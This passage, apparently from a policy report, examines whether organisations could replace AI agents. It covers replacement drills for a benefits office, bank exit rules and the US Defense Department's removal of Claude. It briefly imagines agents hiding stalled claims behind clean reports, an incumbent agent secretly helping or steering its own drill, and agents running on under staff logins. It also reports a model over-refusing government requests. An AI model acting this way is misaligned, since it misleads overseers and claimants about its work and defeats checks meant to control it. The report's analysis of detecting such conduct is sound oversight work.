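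The comparison with electricity is a good argument against requiring people to be able to give up AI altogether. A society that could never go back to doing its accounts by hand might still decide who does them, what the rules are and when to change them. When people can't do without something, this gives power mainly to whoever can withhold it or use it to influence decisions. For electricity, those are the companies and governments that control the supply, and other people can try to restrain them.

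AI agents differ from electricity because they make decisions. Electricity from one power station is much like electricity from another, and customers soon notice when it fails. An agent can reject valid benefit claims for months without any obvious sign of failure, and competing agents may reject them too. If officials also rely on AI to check the claims agent, they may be unable to tell that they should restrain it. The electricity comparison is therefore more convincing for an agent that converts documents between formats than for one that decides who gets a disability benefit.

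Hospitals depend on electricity, and many keep generators that can power operating theatres, though perhaps not every office and corridor. Similarly, a society that depends on AI agents could make sure people can still do a few essential jobs without them, and accept that if it lost the agents, it would do other work badly or not at all for a while.

### What a test of society would measure

No single principal could dismiss every AI agent in a country, so a national test would need different questions from a test for an office. Assessors could start by listing essential services, such as benefits, hospitals, courts and electricity, and then estimate how much of each people could provide without AI after a day, a month and a year. A benefits system would do fairly well if people could pay renewals the next day and decide all new claims within six months, and badly if they could do neither,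 even if it had ten AI agents to choose from.

As with fallback agents, the answers would have to account for many offices needing the same people at once. A government could count the people who have recently done each essential job without AI, and estimate how many more the country could train in a year.

The test would also measure whether a collective decision to restrict AI would hold. Italy's ban is a small example. The regulator imposed it at short notice, and OpenAI answered its concerns within a month, so the decision had some effect on the provider. But some users evaded the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that this was easier on private devices than on company computers, since many employers prohibit the necessary software. A government could probably enforce a rule against agents in its own benefits offices, but would have more trouble stopping millions of people from using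 chatbots at home.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy. That share would be easier to measure, but it would not show whether people could take back any of the work they had delegated.

The hardest thing to measure would be whether people could still decide that they wanted a change. They would need information about how AI was performing from sources other than AI, institutions that could act on it, and enough influence to make those institutions act. A country could keep thousands of trained caseworkers and still fail this part of the test if its politicians no longer had any reason to listen to claimants' complaints.

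## Running a replacement drill

The benefits office thinks that its best alternative agent would deliver $450,000 a month and that switching would cost $1.2 million, but it has never tried switching. Many executives who expect to change AI vendors within weeks have already had a migration go badly, so the office has reason to doubt its figures. It can check them by temporarily having a replacement do the incumbent's work.

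### Tests that already exist

European banks already have to rehearse leaving some of their technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and covers technology services that support a bank's critical or important functions. Under paragraph 8 of the EU's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), a bank must be able to leave the supplier of such a service without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or giving its clients worse service. The bank must identify alternatives, keep exit plans that are "sufficiently tested", and plan for a decline in the quality of the service as well as for the supplier's failure.

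The act does not define "sufficiently", but related rules give some idea of what the EU expects. *Article 10 Exit from and termination of the contractual arrangements* calls for a separate exit plan for each contract, and each plan must allow for the contract ending unexpectedly. *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (2024) requires banks to test their plans for keeping services running against "severe but plausible" scenarios, including political risks in the supplier's home country where relevant. A bank that switches to backup systems in a test must check that its critical functions work for "a sufficient period of time" and that it can return to normal afterwards.

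Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, has a similar policy for "stressed exits", where a firm has to leave a supplier because, for example, the supplier has gone bankrupt. The PRA's *SS2/21* asks firms to test their plans for these exits "as far as possible" and to decide beforehand what would count as success, using measures such as cost, time and functionality. The PRA has no preferred method of exit, as long as customers keep getting important services.

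These rules test whether a firm can keep serving its customers without a supplier, but regulators have published little evidence that firms with tested plans cope better. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance*, which draws on the compliance vendor Copla, describes weak plans that name an alternative supplier even though the firm is not close to signing a contract with it and would need longer than the notice period to bring it in. Copla has a commercial interest in finding such faults, but a supervisor can easily check for them. The article also warns against confusing exit with disaster recovery. A bank that restores its systems on the same supplier's machines learns little about whether it could leave that supplier.

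Some software companies test themselves by causing failures on purpose. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Netflix later rehearsed losing an entire region of Amazon's cloud. In September 2015, when Amazon had a serious outage in one region, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited the rehearsals. This is one company's account of one incident, though it describes a real outage rather than a drill. But Netflix replaces a lost server with an identical copy, so these tests can't show whether it could manage with a different cloud company.

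Compulsory leave in banks is closer to a replacement drill. American bank regulators have long recommended that staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off each year while someone else does their work. Many frauds need constant attention, such as intercepting a letter or moving money before anyone checks a balance, so they tend to be discovered when the thief is away. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, took only four days off in 2007 while he was hiding trades of the kind that cost the bank €4.9 billion. He later told investigators that a trader who takes no holidays doesn't want to leave his book to anyone else. Surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners have found that frauds are smaller at organisations with compulsory leave or job rotation, although these organisations probably have better controls in other ways too.

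Such leave is mainly meant to uncover faults, and a drill could do this too. Suppose the office's agent has been marking awkward claims "awaiting documents" and leaving them there. Its own reports might look fine, but a caseworker who took over the queue would soon ask why 600 people had been waiting since spring. Finding hidden faults may be as useful as confirming that the replacement works.

### Regulators and AI agents

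No regulator appears to have made a firm withdraw an AI agent and show that something else could do its work. DORA's definition of technology services is broad, so a European bank that buys an agent for a critical function probably already needs a tested exit plan for it. If the bank built the agent itself on a rented model, the plan might cover only the model.

Regulators have so far been more interested in switching agents off than in replacing them. According to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), three American regulators were asking banks in October 2026 how they could shut down autonomous systems, but had not yet told them what to do. Supervisors also wanted euro zone banks to be able to switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Restarting an agent doesn't test whether a bank can replace it. *Addressing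 AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter from the European Central Bank's head of supervision to bank chief executives, calls for regularly tested backup and recovery, but as a defence against cyberattacks.

According to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, the Bank of England has run simulations of AI risks that focus on whether trading agents would all sell at once. Seers (2026) reports that it may also ask for "enhanced recovery", which is much closer to a replacement drill because it would let one bank take over another's basic functions during a disruption.

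Singapore's new AI risk guidelines for financial firms cover AI agents and take effect in stages from October 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. A firm should consider limiting, suspending or replacing an outside AI service if it cannot reduce the risks to a level it accepts, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Firms should also assess contingency plans for unexpected behaviour before they adopt such a service, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. A firm could take all these steps without rehearsing a replacement.

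Banks may be ahead of their regulators. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that American banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt that work. The report relies on one unnamed source for this, and the banks have not published results.

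### Four kinds of drill

The benefits office could run anything from a conversation to a surprise withdrawal of its agent.

| Drill | What happens | Cost | Main risk | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Staff talk through what they would do if the agent were gone | A day for ten people, about $4,000 | False confidence | People know their roles and the plan has no obvious gaps |
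| Side-by-side running | Both agents decide the same claims, but only the incumbent's decisions count | About $30,000 for caseworkers to check 1,000 claims, plus fees and set-up | Another firm handles claimants' data | The replacement decides claims well enough |
| Partial cutover | The replacement decides some real claims alone | Much of the cost of a real switch | Some claimants get worse decisions | The replacement can do the whole job on a small scale |
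| Unannounced full cutover | The incumbent loses access without warning and the replacement takes every claim | The same preparation, plus about $70,000 a week in lost work if the replacement is new to the job | Every claimant's payment could be late | The office could do without the incumbent that week |

A tabletop exercise is most useful for finding problems that nobody has thought of. Members of an advisory group on AI in finance favoured this kind of wargaming over forecasting specific outcomes, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). But the office's staff can easily say in such an exercise that they would move 10,000 claims to another agent by Friday, without showing that they can.

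Side-by-side running tests the replacement's judgement without putting claimants' money at risk. However, the incumbent still sends the letters, makes the payments and updates the records, so the office may not notice if the replacement can't do those things. A partial cutover would reveal this, but it wouldn't show whether the replacement's supplier has enough capacity for all 10,000 claims.

Only an unannounced full cutover tests everything at once, and it could leave thousands of people without money. The office should try it only after the replacement has passed a partial cutover, and someone senior should know about it and be able to stop it. For claims that people need paid this week, an announced cutover may be the most the office can responsibly do.

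### The procedure

The steps are much the same for all four, though a tabletop exercise only talks through them.

1. **Choose the function.** The office should test a whole job, including the letters, payments and records, because the parts that nobody thinks about are the likeliest to fail.
2. **Set the pass criteria.** The office decides beforehand that the replacement must get at least 94% of claims right, that no claimant may wait more than ten extra days, and that the tolerated shortfall (D) must be no higher than $125,000 a month, or 25% of the incumbent's value. If it waited for the results, it could choose criteria that it had already met.
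3. **Choose the replacement.** Another provider's agent would test whether the office could leave its provider, and caseworkers would test whether it could do without AI.
4. **Withdraw the incumbent.** The administrator cancels its access to the claims in the drill instead of merely sending it no work. She should also look for tasks that it started earlier and left running. American banks are reviewing kill switches that would find such processes as well as disconnect the agent, according to Reuters.
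5. **Measure.** Caseworkers check a random sample of the replacement's decisions. They also give it past claims that the incumbent got wrong, to estimate the shared fault.
6. **Restore the incumbent or keep the replacement.** Restoring the incumbent can also go wrong. Its records will be out of date, and it might pay claims that the replacement has already paid.
7. **Repair what failed.** The office then repeats that part of the drill, since a repair that nobody has tested is only another estimate.

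The drill also needs a stopping rule, such as ending as soon as 50 payments are late. The PRA tells firms to manage any risks the test itself creates, and gives data theft as an example.

### The office's result

Suppose the office runs a partial cutover for six months. After connecting the alternative agent to its systems and having it certified, the office gives the agent a random tenth of its claims, or 1,000 a month.

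For the first four months, the alternative's work is worth only $20,000 a month. It then settles at $40,000, which would be $400,000 a month if it did as well on all the claims. The office had expected $450,000. The alternative also fails to tell the tax office when claimants start work, because nobody had listed the connection that the incumbent used for this. The engineers find three more unlisted connections. The office can use these results to revise its estimate of what switching without preparation would have cost.

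| Part | Estimate on paper | Estimate after the drill | What the drill showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | $200,000 | $300,000 | There were 12, not eight |
| Instructions and testing | $200,000 | $200,000 | As expected |
| Memory and records | $100,000 | $200,000 | Many of the incumbent's notes were unreadable |
| Recertification | $150,000 | $200,000 | The certifier wanted a second round |
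| Retraining | $100,000 | $100,000 | As expected |
| Lost work | $450,000 | $800,000 | The slow start lasted four months, not two |
| **Switching cost (C)** | **$1.2 million** | **$1.8 million** | |

The tolerated shortfall is therefore

D = ($500,000 − $400,000) + $1.8 million/24 = **$175,000 a month**.

That is 35% of the incumbent's value, compared with 20% on paper. The alternative's lower value accounts for two-thirds of the increase and the higher switching cost for the rest. If the complaint was about a misread rule and the alternative shared 60% of the fault, D would be $437,500, or 87.5%, instead of the $250,000 the office had calculated.

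The wrong figure could have led the office to dismiss its agent when it shouldn't. If the incumbent had been falling short by $120,000 a month, the office would have expected, based on the paper figures, to gain $480,000 over two years by switching, but it would have lost $1.32 million. The drill protects the office from this mistake, even though it also shows that the office depends on the incumbent more than it thought.

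The office had set a limit of 25%, so it failed the drill. But it has already spent $900,000 on connections, instructions, records and certification for the alternative. If it keeps these up to date, a later switch would cost at most another $900,000, and D would fall to $137,500 a month, or 27.5%. If better instructions then raised the alternative's value to $425,000, D would be no more than about $115,000, or 23%. That would meet the limit, but the office would have to rerun part of the drill to check whether the new instructions worked.

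### Length, frequency and judges

A short drill can hide a growing backlog. If the replacement could handle only 90% of the office's claims, it would fall behind by about 33 a day. After two days, caseworkers could clear the backlog with some overtime. After a month, about 1,000 people would be waiting. A full cutover should therefore last at least one payment cycle and preferably include the busiest time of year. A partial cutover should continue until the replacement stops improving. If the office had ended its drill after two months, it would have estimated the alternative's value at $200,000 a month, half of what it turned out to be.

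The right interval between drills depends mainly on how fast the agent and its work change. Providers can retire a model within a year and a half, so an office that runs a drill once a year might test a given model only once. A reasonable schedule would be a side-by-side run every few months, a partial cutover once a year, and an extra drill whenever the office changes the model, adds an important connection or gives the agent a new kind of claim.

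The people who judge the drill should know the work but have no stake in the result. Two commentaries on the European Central Bank's guide on cloud outsourcing differ in emphasis, one stressing independence and the other knowledge of the work. Jones Day's *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025) advises banks to test their exit strategies "with independent verification". PayTechLaw's *ECB Guide on Cloud Outsourcing*, discussing disaster recovery, recommends independent testing by trained internal staff and warns against relying solely on certificates. The office could do both by having its caseworkers mark decisions without knowing which agent made them, and having an auditor from the ministry compare their marks with the pass criteria. Neither the manager who bought the incumbent nor the incumbent's provider should judge.

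### How much a few successes prove

If the office runs a drill every month for a year and passes all 12, it may feel ready for anything. But suppose each drill has the same chance of failing, p, whatever happened in the others. The chance of passing all 12 is then (1 − p)¹². To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, one sets this equal to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ **22%**

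So 12 successes out of 12 are still compatible with a replacement that fails more than one time in five.

| Drills, all passed | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Getting the highest plausible failure rate below 5% takes 59 successes in a row, or almost five years of monthly drills. One failure among the first 12 would raise that rate to 34%, and the office would then need 93 drills in total, with no further failures, to get it below 5%. By then the provider would have retired the model that passed the early drills.

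The office can measure the replacement's accuracy much sooner, because one drill contains many claims. If caseworkers check 1,000 decisions chosen at random and find that 5% are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 3.6% and 6.4%. But all 1,000 decisions followed a single handover, so the office learns almost nothing from them about how often a handover would fail because a password had expired or a supplier had run out of capacity.

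A ministry could get more evidence by pooling results from its offices. If twenty benefits offices each passed three drills, it would have 60 successes, but these would count as 60 independent drills only if the offices were likely to fail for different reasons. If they all used the same replacement, one faulty update could stop it in every office. Separate drills would also miss a shortage of capacity, since a replacement with capacity for only two offices could pass in all twenty if they were tested one at a time.

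Failed drills are more informative than these figures suggest, because the office usually learns what went wrong. An office learns more from the first drill that stops because only one person has the password than it would from several successes. Running a few drills to find faults is sensible, as long as nobody quotes the pass rate as a measure of reliability.

### How drills become ceremonial

An office can keep passing drills without becoming any more able to replace its agent, even if nobody cheats. The people who organise a drill usually want it to go smoothly, and each thing they do to help makes it less like a real dismissal.

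| What happens | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know the date | They clear the backlog or cancel leave the week before | The ministry picks a day within a three-month period |
| The office chooses easy cases | The drill has fewer disputed claims than an ordinary month | Draw claims at random and add some that the incumbent got wrong |
| The incumbent plans the drill or quietly helps | The plan depends on files that only the incumbent updates, or its account shows activity on the drill's claims | People write the plan, and the administrator cancels the incumbent's access |
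| The replacement comes from the same provider | Cancelling the provider's access key stops both agents | Check every layer and use another provider at least once a year |
| Nothing happens after a failure | The same fault appears in two reports running | Give each fault an owner and a deadline, and give the agent no new work until someone has fixed it |

The incumbent may well plan its own drill, because it knows the procedures best and can write a plan in minutes. It might choose claims for which it has left good notes because those are the easiest to hand over. It could also help during the drill without anyone noticing, for example by still writing the morning summaries that the replacement relies on. The drill would then pass only because the incumbent was working. In a full cutover, the provider's bill is a good check, since it should show no use. The administrator should also check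 staff accounts, because an agent could still be working under someone else's login. Reuters reports that banks are studying how to detect agents that use an employee's credentials.

Some advance notice is reasonable in the first few drills, when the office is mostly looking for obvious faults. Later drills should give staff no more warning than a real withdrawal would. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, while users of Claude Fable 5 got none.

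The hardest problem to fix is that a failed drill may have no consequences, because the person who has to report it may be the one who chose the agent. European banks have to report weaknesses found in continuity tests to their management body, and the benefits office could likewise send its results straight to the ministry. But an office that is punished for every failure will run easier drills. It would be better to hold managers responsible for faults they leave unrepaired than for faults they find, and to ask for a harder drill if an office has passed every one for years.

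### Whether drills are worth the cost

The benefits office's drill cost $1.04 million. The office spent $900,000 preparing the alternative and lost another $140,000 because the alternative did less valuable work than the incumbent would have done on the same claims. A sceptic might reasonably ask whether correcting an estimate of a dismissal that may never happen was worth that much.

As well as information, some of the money bought the office an agent that could take over. If the provider withdrew the incumbent without notice in the next two years, an unprepared office that needed six months to get the alternative working would lose $2.4 million of its work and still have to pay the $900,000. The drill would therefore save $3.3 million if a withdrawal happened and nothing if it didn't. It would pay for itself in this way only if the chance of a sudden withdrawal were at least about 32%,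 even before counting the cost of keeping the alternative up to date. That is high for a provider in good standing, so on these figures the sceptic has a strong case.

However, the calculation leaves out the claimants, who might be unable to pay their rent during those six months. It also leaves out the money the office might lose by mistakenly dismissing a provider, or by staying with one that overcharged because it didn't know it could leave. The office could have learned much of this more cheaply. Side-by-side running might have revealed most of the gap in value, which caused two-thirds of the error in D, without the cost of certifying the alternative for live work.

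The office should start with cheap drills and move on to expensive ones only if the replacement passes. If a tabletop exercise shows that nobody has the authority to sign a contract with the replacement's supplier, the office has no reason to pay to connect it yet. A tabletop exercise may be enough for an agent that drafts press releases, but there is a good case for a partial cutover when the agent handles benefit payments, even if the cutover never pays for itself.

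Regulators face the same trade-off on a larger scale. Khaleej Times reports that British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to look at recovery systems entirely separate from their main technology. The newspaper adds that these systems are expensive to build and maintain, and that the authorities plan to work with the industry instead of imposing new requirements.

A drill can also weaken the office's bargaining position. If the provider learned that the office had failed the drill, it would know how much it could overcharge. The office should keep the figures confidential, although the provider may guess them if its agent returns to work two days early.

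### Ability and willingness

A passed drill is good evidence that the office could replace its agent, but weak evidence that it would. Everyone knows the incumbent is coming back, so the head of the office doesn't have to end a contract, defend the bill to a minister or admit that she chose the wrong agent. She might approve a drill every year and still keep an agent that makes bad decisions.

With D at 35%, even a head who was willing to dismiss the agent would gain nothing by dismissing it over a shortfall of $150,000 a month. Lowering D would give her a financial reason to dismiss it sooner, but she may still have personal reasons not to.

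Her choice at the end of a drill is better evidence. If the replacement proved worth more than the incumbent, even after the remaining cost of switching, and she restored the incumbent anyway, an assessor should ask why. She might have a good reason, such as doubts about the supplier's finances. But if she did the same after every such drill, her exit would be nominal, however well the replacements performed.

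She could also commit herself in advance. The PRA expects firms to define indicators that may trigger an exit and to decide who is responsible for activating the plan. The office might adopt a rule to switch if caseworkers find a shortfall above D for three months in a row, unless the minister objects in writing. Someone would then have to sign a decision to keep a failing agent, though the minister could still object every time. Unlike a drill, an unplanned replacement, such as the US Defense Department's removal of Claude, shows whether those in charge will dismiss an agent when they have to live with the consequences.

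## A real dismissal: the US Defense Department and Claude

The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. At the start of 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the department's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. It mostly summarized large amounts of intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that Claude worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent and wasn't connected to anything that could fire a weapon. But developers had also used Claude to build agents that searched data, and other military software depended on it.

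*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that four American AI companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts with the department worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. But Anthropic had needed 18 months of vetting to get its top secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An assessor counting contracts would have found four suppliers, even though only one model was already doing classified work.

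### The dispute over use limits

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The department argued that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law, without needing a supplier's permission. It said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). A spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance, which was already illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The department still objected to the bans,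 partly because it feared that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He said the bans covered broad areas of use and did not interfere with decisions about particular operations, which belonged to the department. He repeatedly offered to help the department remove Claude if it wanted another supplier.

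The bans were only contract terms. The court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the military used the model. But a model can also refuse work because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Defense Department had some reason to worry about refusals, although Anthropic had built a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security work.

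### The order and its exemptions

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the department had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

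These threats are hard to reconcile, because a customer that can easily buy elsewhere has little reason to force a supplier to serve it. Hegseth may have been bluffing about the second threat. If he meant it, he thought the department needed Claude more than his remark about other vendors implied.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, with six months to phase it out. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military used Claude in the war.

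Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Three days later the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo giving commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists". Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that exempt units could keep using Claude after the deadline. Franklin Turner, a contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

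Davies had in effect ordered a replaceability test of every system that used Claude, since a unit that wanted an exemption had to argue that nothing else could do Claude's work. The number of exemptions she granted would be some of the best evidence of how much the department depended on Claude, but the department does not appear to have published the number.

### Moving the work

A source close to Palantir, the defence company that hosted Claude on the classified networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. The software around the model took more work. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and identify targets, relied on instructions and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A source told Reuters in March, in a report carried by Military Times, that Palantir would have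 to rebuild parts of Maven.

That report describes a good deal of reluctance to replace Claude. Developers were frustrated because changing models would mean losing agents they had built. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement, and the chief information officer of one federal agency, expecting a settlement, planned to do the same. Another official said staff were complying to protect their careers, and that people were now doing some of Claude's former work, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel.

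Less than three weeks after the order, Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

The department signed deals for replacements much faster than it could use them. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. In June, more than three months after OpenAI announced its deal, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

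### Conflicting accounts of the result

By autumn, people close to the work disagreed about how far it had progressed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the department's talks with Anthropic, gave figures to reporters, including Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Former officials, contractors and others gave the BBC a different account, in a report that MyJoyOnline republished. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, then gave his own account on television, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026).

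| Who | When | Claim | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emil Michael | 10 September | About 90% of the classified work had moved, and all the Maven work had moved "months ago" | He led the failed talks and has defended the decision to leave |
| The BBC's sources | Published 5 October | The department was still using Claude the week before, including for operations against Iran, and Claude was embedded in Maven | Mostly unknown, because several were anonymous; some may have preferred Claude or had contracts at stake |
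| The department | 5 October | It had ceased to use Anthropic's products | It had missed its own deadline |
| Shyam Sankar | 11 October | The department had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact | His company runs Maven and, he says, grows because customers can switch models |

MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that the department gave the same statement to a second outlet, but repeating the statement did not make it better evidence.

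Michael and the BBC's sources contradict each other about Maven, unless Michael meant that Maven's work could now run on other models. Sankar said that people building applications choose which model to use, so some analysts may have kept choosing Claude after Palantir added the alternatives. Some of the BBC's sources had also left the department, so their information may have been out of date.

Michael's 90% is hard to interpret because he did not say what he was counting. If he was counting systems, the remaining 10% could have included the ones people used most. Organisations also tend to move the easy work first, so the last 10% may have been the most difficult.

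No public source measured whether the quality of the work changed. To support Sankar's claim of no operational impact, the department would need to compare analysts' speed and error rates on similar reports before and after the change, and identify any work they stopped doing. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts are impressions, and both could be true because the models changed over those six months.

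One official told Vincent that, with a personal Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. The time saved is therefore weak evidence about Claude itself, since a better model on the same platform might have saved very little time.

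Whichever account is right, the department had no replacement working on its classified networks when it dismissed Claude, and it went on using Claude in a war for months after calling its supplier a security risk. It then moved most of the work to other companies' models, but even on Michael's account about a tenth was still on Claude after 195 days. Moving Maven off Claude was probably finished by July if Michael is right, but took about seven months if the BBC's sources are.

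### The right to dismiss

Anthropic sued in two courts, but neither case cast doubt on the department's right to choose its suppliers. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing any business with the company. But the court also said the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

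On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to fear that restrictions could make important military operations fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The law covers suppliers who could manipulate their products. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By that reasoning, most AI providers could be supply chain risks, because they also train and update their models.

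The case is still open. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, arguing that the judges had read a law aimed at hostile foreign actors so broadly that it covers nearly every government contractor. The government opposed the request in November, as *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. If Anthropic won, the department would lose the designation but could still refuse to buy Claude. Its right to dismiss Claude, which is what the replaceability test concerns, was therefore never in much doubt.

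### Ability, and help from the incumbent

In February, the department could have stopped using Claude at once only by leaving some classified work undone or giving it back to people. By October it apparently had working alternatives. Its ability to stop using Claude was therefore much more credible after the dismissal than before, which is the reverse of what an assessor would recommend.

The department also had time, which a customer often lacks. It required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic did not try to leave early. Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat.

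A provider that wanted to harm the department would have had few ways to do it. Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running on a national security system, so it presumably could not have switched off the copies on the classified networks. It could have refused to provide new versions or technical help. A benefits office that reaches its model over the internet is more vulnerable, as the sudden loss of Claude Fable 5 showed in June. The department's experience is therefore a fair guide to a planned dismissal, but a poor guide to losing a model without warning.

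### Willingness

Few organisations have given such clear evidence that they would dismiss an AI provider. Trump and Hegseth gave up a model they knew the military valued, just before a war, when no other model was ready to replace it on the classified networks. Unlike the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman, they did not reverse the decision when people objected.

The department's leaders wavered. According to the California court, the department was still negotiating a contract shortly after the designation and told Anthropic "we are very close here". Staff who delayed the replacement in the hope of a settlement may have judged their superiors' intentions quite accurately. Their reluctance also shows why one person's willingness to replace an agent may not be enough. The head of a benefits office might need only a signature and a few technicians to switch agents, but Hegseth's order depended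 on thousands of people who had reasons to put it off.

The department was willing to dismiss Claude over Anthropic's terms for supplying it. Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance. Officials might be much slower to dismiss a model that regularly misread satellite images but whose provider accepted all their terms, because they would first have to notice the errors and then admit they had relied on them.

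It is also unclear whether the department has given up Claude entirely. On 20 November a television interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities," and added that the Pentagon was not using it for supply chain activities or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This denial is narrower than the 5 October statement. He may have been speaking loosely, but in May he had described Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, as a separate matter for the whole government.

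People can also bring a model back into use without a decision from anyone in charge. In October WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude Code agent to an unclassified Pentagon system, where it ran for about two months, according to International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. Accenture says that an independent investigation found no merit in the allegations, and it is unclear whether the agent ran before or after the ban. Still, an assessor checking whether Claude was gone would have to inspect the systems as well as the memos.

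### Whether the replacements differ

The department now has more alternatives than it did in February. Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any model might fall behind its rivals. If the department keeps several models working on the same tasks, it should be able to replace a supplier more easily next time.

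It is less clear that the department escaped the restrictions it was complaining about. OpenAI says its contracts with the department prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the complaint was that Anthropic banned two uses, most of it appears to apply to OpenAI too.

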